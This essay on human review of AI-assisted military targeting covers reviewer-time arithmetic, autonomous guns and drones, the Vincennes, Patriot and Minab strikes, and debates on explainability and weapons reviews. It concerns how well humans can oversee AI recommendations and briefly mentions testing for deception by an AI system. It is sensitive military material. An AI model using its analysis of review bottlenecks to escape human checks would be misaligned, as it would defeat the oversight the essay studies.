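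The two sides may disagree partly because the military is describing its rules and the officers are describing practice. An army can order an independent examination that an officer then finishes in 20 seconds. But the two sides also contradict each other on whether the software rated people at all, and the case files that could settle that are secret. Only six officers spoke, all anonymously, but they were describing their own work, and the military did not say in its reply how long reviewers took.

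### The arithmetic of review

The average time available for each recommendation follows from a simple formula:

time per item = reviewers × working time ÷ items

If 20 reviewers each work 12 hours and receive 1,000 recommendations between them, they have 14.4 minutes for each one. That is about as long as automated software needs to group the features behind a single token of a language model's output. Spending two hours analysing each recommendation would require 167 people working 12 hours each. At the leaked capacity of 5,000 targets a day, it would require 833 people.

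Recommendations seldom arrive evenly. A satellite passes over, or an enemy unit starts to move, and hundreds may come in together.

| Situation, with 20 reviewers | Working time | Items | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items arrive evenly | 12 hours | 1,000 | 14.4 minutes |
| Two people must check every item | 12 hours | 1,000 | 7.2 minutes per person |
| Half of the items need an answer within one hour | 1 hour | 500 | 2.4 minutes |
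| The other half arrive over the rest of the shift | 11 hours | 500 | 26.4 minutes |
| A sudden burst | 10 minutes | 300 | 40 seconds |

In the shift with the busy hour, the average is still 14.4 minutes per item, but the half of the items that arrive in that hour get only 2.4 minutes each. A commander who saw only the daily average would not notice this. Giving each of those items 14.4 minutes would take 120 reviewers instead of 20.

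The reviewers could instead take the full 14.4 minutes per item. They would then clear about 83 an hour, so some 417 items would be waiting at the end of the busy hour, and the last of them would wait five hours. The delay does no harm if the target is a bridge, but a truck will probably have driven off by then. Everyone in the room knows this, which puts pressure on reviewers to go faster.

The formula gives an upper limit on the average time per check, since reviewers also eat, hand over shifts and answer the phone. Actual checks can be much shorter. For the officer in the +972 investigation, sixty targets at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes, a small part of a working day. Unless other duties filled the rest, a shortage of hours can't explain such short checks. The officers' explanation was that superiors wanted more targets and had told them to treat the machine's output much like an order.

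High output does not prove that review was short, either. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the division behind the Gospel had hundreds of officers and soldiers. How many of them reviewed targets is unknown, but if 200 had each spent 12 hours a day on its 100 daily targets, each target would have got 24 hours of work. The Pentagon could presumably find 167 reviewers among Maven's 50,000 users, though they would need the right training and sometimes language skills.

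### Weapons whose single outputs nobody reviews

A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its final two kilometres in under seven seconds, which is too fast for extra staff to make a difference to a warship's last line of defence. Crews can therefore set close-in guns to detect, track and fire by themselves. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that such air defences complete an engagement without human intervention, but only within a narrow range of conditions and according to parameters that a person has set in advance.

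People review the system before it fires, when they decide whether to switch the gun to automatic, which directions it may cover and what counts as a threat. Most of these systems identify targets by speed and heading, so the crew can also know the rule they are approving.

Drones that steer themselves over the last stretch are harder to classify. The Lieber Institute article mentions quadcopters in Ukraine that use AI to lock onto targets. Typically an operator chooses the target on a video screen and the drone then follows it alone, which helps when jamming cuts the radio link. A drone that covers the last 300 metres at 30 metres per second flies for ten seconds. At 30 video frames per second, its tracking model makes 300 estimates of the target's position in that time, and nobody checks any of them. If the tracker switches from an army truck to the bus beside it, the operator may have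 no video and no way to call off the attack.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) classes this kind of guidance as physical control rather than decision support. The two depend on different safeguards. A self-guiding drone or an automatic gun is acceptable only if testing and preset limits are good enough, because there is no later check. For Maven or Lavender, officials cite the person who approves each recommendation as the safeguard. If that person has 40 seconds and no independent evidence, the system is checked little more than the gun is, and it lacks the gun's narrow limits.

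Those limits are also much easier to set at sea, because few things near a warship fly towards it at 300 metres per second, whereas a city street may contain dozens of trucks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, warns about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence to ground operations and cities, partly because nobody can reliably predict how trained models will behave in conditions unlike their training data. The report still accepts that the military case for autonomy is serious.

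### The official defence and the September hearing

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, as saying that people would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) also states that humans select all the targets, in line with existing policy. But "select" can describe a commander who finds a launcher in raw images or one who accepts the first entry on a ranked list.

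Stanley's defence of the software is more substantial. Analysts used to switch between eight disconnected screens, and Maven's engineers worked with them to design tools around how people make decisions. On this view, the software saves time on gathering information and leaves the judgement to the analyst. Suppose an analyst used to spend 100 minutes per target collecting material and 20 minutes thinking about it. If software collects the material in one minute, a 14.4-minute review still leaves over 13 minutes for thinking. Thinking time falls by about a third, although total time falls by 88 per cent.

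That argument is good only if people learn nothing from collecting the information themselves. An analyst who opens five files may notice that two of them contradict each other, or that the newest is three years old, and a summary can leave out both facts. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, supports balancing humans and machines but told Albergotti that there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

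Reviewers do catch some mistakes. The AI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a language model that mistranslated an Arabic word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a targeting list. Someone noticed the error, but Khlaaf doubts that operators under time pressure would usually double-check. The example is consistent with that doubt, since one known catch doesn't show how many similar errors got through. It also suggests that reviewers need access to the original Arabic, because a person who saw only the English text would have had little reason to question it.

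Witnesses raised these doubts on 16 September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House. They said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The five witnesses listed in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university ethics centre.

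One of these organisations, Human Rights Watch, had already gone further in June, when its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) called for openness about AI's role and an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states agree on rules. According to Just Security's article on the military AI bills that senators introduced in May and June 2026, the bills do not specify how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs for the review to work as a safeguard.

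The witnesses' warning is plausible, given the experiments on overreliance and how little time a burst leaves for each decision, but it is still an inference about what happens in operations rooms. None of the witnesses spoke for the military, and the officials who could describe the reviews from the inside have mostly talked about how fast they are.

### What outsiders cannot see

The biggest gap in public knowledge is what a reviewer sees. The Pentagon's demonstration shows how to move a detection into the targeting process, but not what evidence accompanies a real target. Fourteen minutes could be plenty if the screen gives the date of every image, the model's confidence and its alternative labels, but of little use if it shows only a symbol and two sentences of summary. Probasco and colleagues reviewed many such products but acknowledged that they lacked exact information about how each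 one worked internally.

Outsiders also do not know how often reviewers reject a recommendation, and the rejection rate alone would be hard to interpret. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who reject only those 50 have a rejection rate of 5 per cent, but so do careless reviewers who reject 50 at random and catch only two or three of the errors. A rate near zero could mean that the software is rarely wrong or that nobody is checking its recommendations.

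Knowing the software's error rate would help, but the public figures are old. Just Security recounts that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow. Stanley now says that advanced AI is often more accurate than any analyst alone, but gives no number. The models have surely improved a great deal, but their current accuracy in snow, dust or smoke is not public.

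An armed force could measure the quality of its reviews by slipping in recommendations it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewers stop. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-ray display. In the example above, such a test would quickly show which reviewers were careful. No military has published results from a test like this.

According to Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it*, when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it answered that it was impossible to determine whether its forces had used AI. If that is accurate, an investigator of those strikes could not even find out whether there was a prediction to trace.

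## What accident investigators could reconstruct

Investigators have learned much more when a system stored its data and they had access to it. After an American cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, the US Navy could compare the crew's memories with computer tapes. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003, British and American inquiries could examine the rules that led the system to misidentify them. Neither system contained a learned model. Such models were in wide use by February 2026, when an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, but the public still does not know whether one contributed to the mistake.

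### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later, the ship's crew, who thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter, destroyed it with missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system collected radar tracks and displayed them in the operations room. Its large screens showed each aircraft's position and course but not its altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare successive altitude readings on a small screen. A crew member, not Aegis, classified the airliner as a fighter after an IFF query seemed to return a code that Iranian F-14s used, and the identification quickly spread through the room.

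Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. Rogers was also directing the gun battle, and the ship was turning hard because one of its guns had jammed.

Aegis had recorded its radar tracks and IFF replies on tape, so Fogarty's team could check the crew's memories against the sensor data.

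| | What the crew believed | What the tapes contained |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Descending towards the ship | A steady climb, to about 12,000 feet when the missiles were launched |
| Speed | Increasing, as in an attack | About 380 knots, normal for a climbing airliner |
| IFF reply | A military code | A civilian code only |
| Route | Off the centre line of the civilian airway | Off the centre line but inside the airway |

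The crew were right only about the route, and they drew the wrong conclusion from it.

The inquiry could explain the military code fairly well. An operator had to set the distance from which the IFF equipment accepted replies, and had probably left it set to the airport's distance after the airliner took off. The code would have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The belief that the airliner was descending was much harder to explain, because the tapes recorded no descent. Fogarty attributed it to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously fit new information to what they already expect.

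Later analysts suggested a more mechanical cause. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the software kept one and reused the other for a distant American aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have got the American aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's. The remedy would be better training or a clearer display if Fogarty was right, and a change to the numbering if the later analysts were. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is correct, and both could be.

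The correct interpretation was available in time. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat. On the Vincennes, an officer warned that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged the warning. The crew could have reached the correct conclusion from the data they had by noticing that the aircraft was climbing, without an explanation of any computer's reasoning.

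Good records did not guarantee a complete public account. The Navy knew where the Vincennes was when it fired, but Admiral William Crowe, the country's top military officer at the time, did not acknowledge until a 1992 television appearance that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes misread correct data. In 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait had one minute to decide whether to fire at a returning Tornado jet. They correctly read the label on their screen, "anti-radiation missile", but the system had misclassified the jet.

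A faithful explanation of a bad rule can make the rule's output more convincing. If the screen had also shown that the label was based on a fast, steep descent and no IFF reply, that explanation would have been faithful to the computer's rules. The crew would probably have fired anyway, because both reasons were true of the Tornado.

Information from outside the battery would have helped the crew more. The British board of inquiry found that the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. The board thought a better picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path was about to change. But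 instructors had taught the crew to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The board was less sure why the Tornado did not answer the IFF query. Ground engineers had checked the IFF equipment before the flight, but the board found no firm evidence that the equipment had answered any query during the mission. It considered a power failure the most likely cause. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of IFF query. Having those codes might have saved the two airmen if the Tornado had lost only its encrypted replies, but not if its IFF equipment had lost all power.

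On 2 April 2003, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had misidentified the jet as a ballistic missile, which leaves even less time for a decision. According to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not mean for them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as they were ready. An investigator would therefore find an order to prepare the launchers but no human approval of the shot.

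The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in the war and published a short summary in January 2005. It found that the encrypted IFF system performed very poorly and that the batteries did not share information well enough with the rest of the air defences. It also criticised the Patriot's largely automatic operation, which designers had intended for heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few missiles that the batteries had to engage, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

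The board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries in the region had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. If they mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in a million observations, they would still make a few such mistakes on average. Ordinary testing could easily miss a fault that rare, because testers need about three million observations without a mistake to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in a million.

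Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine Iraqi missiles in the war, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, destroyed a friendly aircraft. A crew about to fire should care more about the second figure, because the first includes all the flights during which no alarm appeared.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, wrote that operational tests before the war had revealed the Patriot's tendency to misclassify tracks, and that the Army had not dealt with it properly. The inquiries could trace the mistakes back through the crews' actions, the classification rules, the training and the testing, partly because each had left something investigators could read.

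Engineers could understand the software on both the Vincennes and the Patriots, so replacing a neural network with readable rules would not by itself give a crew with one minute a real chance of finding an error.

### The school in Minab, 2026

The Minab strike was the deadliest reported strike of the 2026 war against Iran. Airwars has identified 157 people killed in the strike, including 123 children, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Airwars estimates that the strike killed 157 to 168 people in total. Iranian state media have given higher figures, but Airwars worked from individual names.

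The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building had once belonged to the base, but the authorities had fenced it off and turned it into a school more than ten years before the strike. The American target database apparently still listed it as military. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites two people briefed on the preliminary findings, who said that staff at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

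According to press reports that 25 senators summarised in a letter dated 13 July (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database. An American official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school.

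In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the database also contained alerts that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date, and that senior commanders had bypassed them. Two sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

An age warning, like the one suggested for the water tanker, directly flags the kind of mistake made in Minab. Such warnings apparently existed there and did not help, possibly because so many entries were out of date that a warning did little to distinguish one from another. If 800 of 1,000 targets carry the same warning, a commander who takes it seriously has to postpone most of the attack.

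The target was a fixed site that analysts had years to examine, so nobody had to recognise it in a minute. The senators wrote that the administration had also spent weeks planning the war. The pressure seems to have come from the number of targets and the date of the attack.

A useful check would have been quick. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that the school had a website and had been visible online for years. If a basic web and map search takes five minutes, searching for 1,000 targets takes 83 hours, or one long day's work for seven people. This estimate is optimistic because some searches would need a Persian speaker and many would find nothing useful. Even so, the military could probably have made these checks at the pace of the first day.

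### What the Minab investigation has established

According to Cohen, the military completed two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, the New York Times (2026) had reported the preliminary finding of American fault, and *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a formal investigation had begun.

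Public evidence supported the same conclusion. Verified video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base on the same day, and experts found that photographed fragments were consistent with Tomahawk parts. Just Security noted that the United States is the only country in the war known to use the missile. Just Security describes three strikes, but the Associated Press could not verify how many weapons hit the school.

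After a strike of this importance, analysts usually carry out a third stage of damage assessment, in which they go through all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this review by early July. They also said Central Command had restricted access to the interviews with service members, so commanders who were still planning strikes could not learn from them. A US official disputed the criticism and said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. One source replied that the two could have gone ahead at the same time.

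The investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures going back years and involving many layers of the organisation. That may be true, since the inquiry would have to cover the 2019 note, every later review and the final approval. But the delay also suited an administration under pressure to show the war had gone well. President Trump told reporters in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible.

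An American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Less than a month later, the Pentagon had accepted responsibility and described what had gone wrong. The Pentagon still had not acknowledged the Minab strike four months after it happened. The Minab inquiry had a longer history to examine, but that does not explain the delay in acknowledging the strike.

The Pentagon had still not published the report by mid-October. Senior officials intended to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026), which relayed a report in *The Straits Times*. The public account of the causes therefore comes from leaks and letters summarising them. Several news organisations have separately confirmed the old data, but the claim that commanders ignored warnings comes mainly from CNN's unnamed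 sources.

Other causes may have contributed along with the old data. A former Pentagon official told Associated Press that the strike was a natural result of staff cuts in the offices that work to reduce civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who had worked in one of those offices, said the cuts had stopped its work updating lists of protected sites such as schools and hospitals. An up-to-date list could have revealed the error even though the target database was wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is a legal question as well as a technical one.

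### What nobody has said about AI's part

Soon after the strike, many commentators blamed AI, largely because the military was known to be using Claude and the Maven system in the campaign. Albergotti's sources instead blamed intelligence staff, who they said had overlooked changes in the satellite images, including new walls and a separate entrance, and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. Officials who spoke to the New York Times also thought the strike probably resulted from ordinary human error.

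This explanation of where the error began is better supported, because a language model that arrived in Maven in 2024 cannot have caused an analyst's note from 2019 to go missing. But the sources are weaker on the last days before the strike. Some were former officials who inferred how the military had probably selected this target from how it usually selects targets. They did not know, for example, whether anyone had asked for software to compare old and new satellite images of the compound.

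An old database entry could also have passed through several models before reaching a commander. Software might have ranked the compound above other sites, or written a summary that left out the age of the intelligence. Published accounts do not establish whether either happened. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is accurate, it does not establish that the school was one of them, or that a person would have left it off the list.

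Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people. That depends on what information it gets. A program that compared recent images with old ones might well have flagged the new entrance, and one that searched the web could have found the school. A language model given only the database entry would have repeated that the building was a naval facility, probably in fluent, confident prose.

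Whether people or AI were to blame also depends partly on how blame is defined, as in the experiments on failed chains of AI agents. Whoever failed to update the database is to blame if we look for the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the strike. If we look instead for the last person who could have stopped it, the commanders who approved the target despite the warnings are to blame. A model that passed on the old entry without flagging it would not be blamed under either definition, even if a better model would have caught the mistake.

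With a good provenance record, an investigator could quickly answer most of these questions. The record would show whether a model had ranked the compound, what any summary contained and whether the warning was on the screen when someone approved the target. The Pentagon's investigators may already have read such a record, but the Pentagon's answer about the 2024 strikes in Iraq suggests that there may not be one.

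### Where learned models would make reconstruction harder

In all three cases, somebody on the same side had information that would have prevented the deaths. The captain of the Sides saw that the airliner was no threat, the Royal Air Force knew that one of its jets was coming home, and an analyst had written that the building seemed to be a school. This information either did not reach the person who made the decision or did not change that person's mind, and an explanation of the output on the screen would not have supplied it.

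The inquiries were also much better at establishing what data existed than at explaining why people believed something else. Fogarty could prove that the airliner was climbing, but "scenario fulfillment" was a guess about what several people had been thinking. A learned model is easier to investigate than a crew in this respect, because engineers can rerun a stored model from the same state with one input changed, as often as they like, which is impossible with a sailor.

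If a neural network had labelled the Tornado a missile, the British board could have run the network on thousands of variations of the Tornado's track, even though it could not have read the network's criteria. Testing 20 angles of descent, 20 speeds and 10 headings, each with and without an IFF reply, would take 8,000 runs, or 80 seconds at a hundredth of a second each. The results might have shown that the network classified almost every track above a certain speed and angle as a missile. The board could then have concluded that the classification was much too broad, as it did about the written rules.

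That test would work only if the investigators varied the right things. A written rule lists everything the computer takes into account, but a network might have reacted to some detail of the radar signal that nobody thought to change. The 8,000 runs would then give a misleading picture of its behaviour.

The investigators would also need the exact network that was running that night. If developers had kept updating it during the 12-month inquiry, tests of the latest version might not have reproduced the error. The Patriot's written criteria could change too, but a person can compare the old and new versions line by line, and would learn almost nothing from comparing two sets of several million weights that way.

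A network is also harder to repair than a written rule. An engineer can narrow a rule, as the British board wanted, and see exactly which tracks it no longer covers. The engineer would have to retrain a network with more examples of descending jets. This might fix the Tornado's case but also change the labels of other tracks, including real missiles, so the engineer would have to test the whole network again.

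The Minab error is easier to trace because it was in a database. An entry has a date and usually an author, and officials seem to have understood the basic mistake within about a week. If an image model had instead classified the compound as "military facility" with a score of 0.93, investigators would have had no outdated entry or missed update to find. A heat map might have suggested that the model relied on the outer wall, which the school shared with the base, but investigators could not have been sure that the map correctly showed what the model had used.

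Investigators would also want to know which other schools were on the target list. With a database, staff can search for every entry that nobody has checked for five years and look at those sites first. They can't search for a model's mistakes by date, so they would have to collect images of hundreds of known schools near military bases, run the model on all of them and count how many it called military. This would give them an error rate, but they would still have to look at each real target to find the schools.

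## Whether law and policy should require each output to be explained

Inquiries look for reasons after an attack, but a stricter rule would bar commanders from acting on a model's output until they had an account of why the model gave it. None of the main policy texts contains such a rule. Some lawyers think the law of war already points towards one, because commanders have to justify their attacks. Critics think operators have more pressing needs, and that explanations could make them less careful.

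### The reasons a commander needs

The law of war judges an attack largely by what the commander knew and concluded at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried the German general Lothar Rendulic on charges that included laying waste to northern Norway while retreating from Soviet troops. The threat had been smaller than Rendulic believed, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have reached his decision from the facts as he saw them. A court might likewise excuse a commander who attacks the wrong target today, but it would ask which facts the commander had relied on. A commander who could say only that the software had labelled the target a launcher would have a weak answer.

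Sullivan makes a related argument in the Lieber Institute article on targeting, starting with the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians. Sullivan thinks AI is most promising here, and may well recognise obvious targets such as tanks better than people do. Civilians who take part in the fighting are harder to judge, because they lose their protection while they do so and no treaty defines taking part. Under a US naval handbook, combatants must make an "honest determination" from all the relevant facts available. A risk score of seven out of ten contains no such facts, so a combatant who sees only the score cannot tell whether a man carried ammunition or telephoned a cousin who did.

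The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Sullivan cites Germany's position that military advantage cannot be calculated in the abstract. If software weighed harm against advantage, a commander might not know how it had valued each, and investigators would find any flaws hard to detect even afterwards.

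How much explanation a commander needs depends on what the software returns. If it estimates that 12 civilians are in a building, the commander mostly needs to know how uncertain the figure is and how old the data are. If it returns "proportionate", the output is a value judgement that the law leaves to the commander. An explanation would help the commander notice this, but it is simpler not to use software for that judgement.

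Commanders must also take precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Sullivan argues that verification is difficult for someone who does not know what information led to a recommendation or how much weight the system gave it. That is true when the only evidence is inside the system. But an analyst with a second, sharper photograph can verify that a vehicle is a launcher without knowing why the model flagged it.

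The word "feasible" also makes the duty depend on how much time is available. A missile crew with one minute has no duty to do a two-hour analysis, but an analyst studying a bridge that will still be there next week has much less excuse for not opening the original images. Sullivan wants governments to make explainability a priority again, which is broader and less strict than requiring an explanation for every output.

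The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has also called for explanation, but of a weapon's effects rather than each output. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In August 2026 it set out elements for a binding treaty, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people (ICRC, 2026).

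Explaining an effect can be much easier than explaining an output. When an anti-tank mine destroys a truck, it is enough to explain that the truck's weight set off the mine. But when a drone switches from an army truck to a bus, explaining the effect means explaining why the tracking model switched. In that case, the ICRC's wording would require much the same as a rule about outputs.

### Wood's case for predictable systems

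In 2024, Wood argued that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair military AI. When a weapon operates alone, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. Reading explanations in advance would not work either, because the weapon might encounter its target from any angle, in any light and at any temperature. A list of explanations covering every combination would be too long to use, and a shorter list might omit the conditions the weapon encounters.

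If a person can intervene, Wood argues, a short explanation leaves out the subtle factors behind an output, while a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require an engineer's training to understand. Wood also borrows an example from Cynthia Rudin in which a network analyses a photograph of a dog. The heat map showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". A soldier who saw only the "flute" map could not tell from it that the label was absurd.

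Wood's main worry is that officials might treat explainability as a "check box" and conclude that a system is safe to use because it provides explanations. They might then assign it to people who trained on a different system or had little training at all. Experiments partly support this concern. Explanations of drone alerts made reviewers more confident in the system without helping them notice its errors. But those experiments tested individual users, and there is no comparable evidence that armed forces cut training when they buy explainable software.

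According to Wood, operators instead need to be able to predict how a system will behave. Wood compares them to dog handlers and uses a pet Labrador called Buddy as an example. Buddy has at least six kinds of sniffing, and Wood can tell whether the dog is looking for a toilet spot or has found food. Food makes the sniffing "faster and more frantic", but a stranger given that description would not know what to compare the sniffing with. An animal psychologist might understand more about why dogs sniff and still predict Buddy's behaviour less well than the dog's owner.

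Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the comparison into a way of organising military teams. Handlers would join while engineers were still training a model, and would see its data and its mistakes. They would try to trick it to learn its limits, and help with repairs after missions. Because they knew the system so well, they would be responsible for what it did, as a soldier is responsible for deciding when to let a combat dog off the leash.

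Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. Unlike a dog's mistake, which is confined to one animal, a flaw in a model may be present in every drone that runs it. Handlers would also have to look for different warning signs, because models make mistakes as a result of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference rather than fear or excitement. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines, and one reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a bomb-disposal robot.

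The 2026 paper also concedes that an explanation could help a handler who already knows a system well predict its behavior, though it could also dull the handler's instincts. Wood thinks only research on real teams, with and without explanations, can show which effect is larger.

### Each argument against the other's best example

Wood considers the USS Vincennes the clearest example of a disaster that explanations would not have prevented, because the failure was in how the crew worked with the system and with other ships. Sullivan could fairly reply that the crew failed to verify their target, but they needed a better display of altitude to do that.

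A strict rule would also prohibit the automatic guns that defend warships, since nobody can read an explanation in the seven seconds before a missile hits. In the Lieber Institute article on AI and the black box, Boothby points out that a law allowing only explainable autonomy would prohibit capabilities that science is already producing, and expects states fighting for survival to pursue them anyway. That is a good reason to doubt that a ban would work, but whether the weapons are lawful is a separate question.

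Wood's argument is weaker in Sullivan's hardest case, which is deciding whether a particular man is a fighter. Dog owners learn what sniffing means because they soon see what the dog has found. The Israeli officers who described approving names in about 20 seconds would seldom have learned which names were wrong. Years of such work could make someone feel familiar with a system without making them any better at predicting its errors. Knowing that one name in ten is wrong is not enough either, because the officer has to decide about a particular name. The officer needs the messages and sightings behind that name's score, and some idea of which of them affected it most.

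The handler model would also be hard to apply to Maven. Its 50,000 users cannot all attend the training of its models, and commercial companies trained some of those models for general use. An update can also change a model overnight, whereas a dog keeps the same brain for its whole career. The comparison works much better for a small team with its own drone.

Wood's example of acceptable opacity also applies less well at longer range. In 2020, AI pilots beat human pilots in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA. Wood argues that nobody needs to explain each of the AI pilots' decisions, because mistakes about the target are unlikely in a fight between jets. That is plausible at close range, once someone has identified the opponent, but American forces shot down friendly jets at longer range in 2003 and 2024.

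Sullivan compares commanders with police officers, who must give evidence and reasons to justify an arrest. But American law can let police act on a dog's unexplained signal. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a police dog called Aldo had signalled that there were drugs in a truck. Without requiring anyone to establish what Aldo had smelled, the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a dog's good results in controlled tests can be enough reason to trust its signal and search a vehicle, unless the defence shows otherwise.

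The ruling supports Wood because it allows tested reliability to stand in for an explanation. However, the signal only justified a search, which would quickly show what was in the truck. A strike has no such check. So an unexplained risk score might justify sending a drone for a closer look, but not attacking.

### Whether test results can replace an explanation

Police searched the truck and found ingredients for making methamphetamine, but none of the drugs that Aldo had learned to detect. The dog had led them to a criminal, possibly for the wrong reason. Boothby raises the possibility that an AI system might similarly pass its tests for reasons that have little to do with the targets, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

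Suppose testers show two detectors 500 rocket launchers and 500 ordinary trucks. All but five of the launchers stand on sand, and all but five of the trucks stand on tarmac. The first detector uses the vehicle's appearance and the second has learned to use only the ground, but both classify 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. If an enemy then parks its launchers on a motorway, the second detector will classify all of them as trucks.

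The testers could tell the detectors apart by photographing another 100 trucks on sand. The first detector would get about 99 right and the second none. Better tests can therefore reveal a wrong reason without explaining an individual output. But the testers have to suspect that the ground matters, and they could suspect countless other things, such as shadows, camera height or the time of day.

A heat map could help testers here by highlighting the sand and suggesting what to test next. A misleading map might waste an afternoon of the testers' time, whereas an operator who trusts one may attack the wrong vehicle. This difference strongly supports Wood's view that explanations belong mainly with designers and troubleshooters, because they can check an explanation before anyone relies on it.

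Boothby also considers the objection that people make mistakes too, and Wood adds that we trust other people without seeing into their minds. Boothby replies that we can identify, understand and learn from human errors, which may be impossible with AI, or at least impossible in time. This reply is only partly convincing, because engineers can rerun a stored model, which they can't do with a human crew. People do have an advantage before a weapon is fired, because a captain can ask an officer where an altitude reading came from and get an answer in seconds that someone else can check.

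Boothby expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and set different thresholds for different uses. Most uses of force would need a high score, and a decision to launch a nuclear weapon might need ten out of ten. Testing alone cannot justify a score of ten, because a run of faultless trials cannot rule out a rare mistake. A government that enforced that threshold would therefore have to keep AI out of launch decisions.

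### What a weapons review can measure

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires states to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but also reviews its weapons. According to Boothby, a reviewer normally considers only the circumstances in which the armed force intends to use the weapon. Tests of an AI system therefore need to match the kind, source and amount of data it will receive and the tasks it will perform.

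Testers can measure how often a system is wrong under each set of conditions and how quickly it responds. They can also check whether its scores match its accuracy, for example whether about 80 in 100 labels with a score of 0.8 are correct. If they include trained crews in the tests, they can count how many errors the crews catch.

Boothby also wants them to find out whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed, for example because of hacking, corrupted software or deception by the AI. Boothby says testers need a complete list of the possible causes to do this. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network. As Boothby points out, a system can also make mistakes while working as designed, and then it has no fault to report. The detector that gave the water tanker a score of 0.81 for "launcher" may have been working as designed.

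Average error rates can hide serious weaknesses, as in this invented test of a vehicle detector.

| Conditions | Test images | Errors | Error rate |
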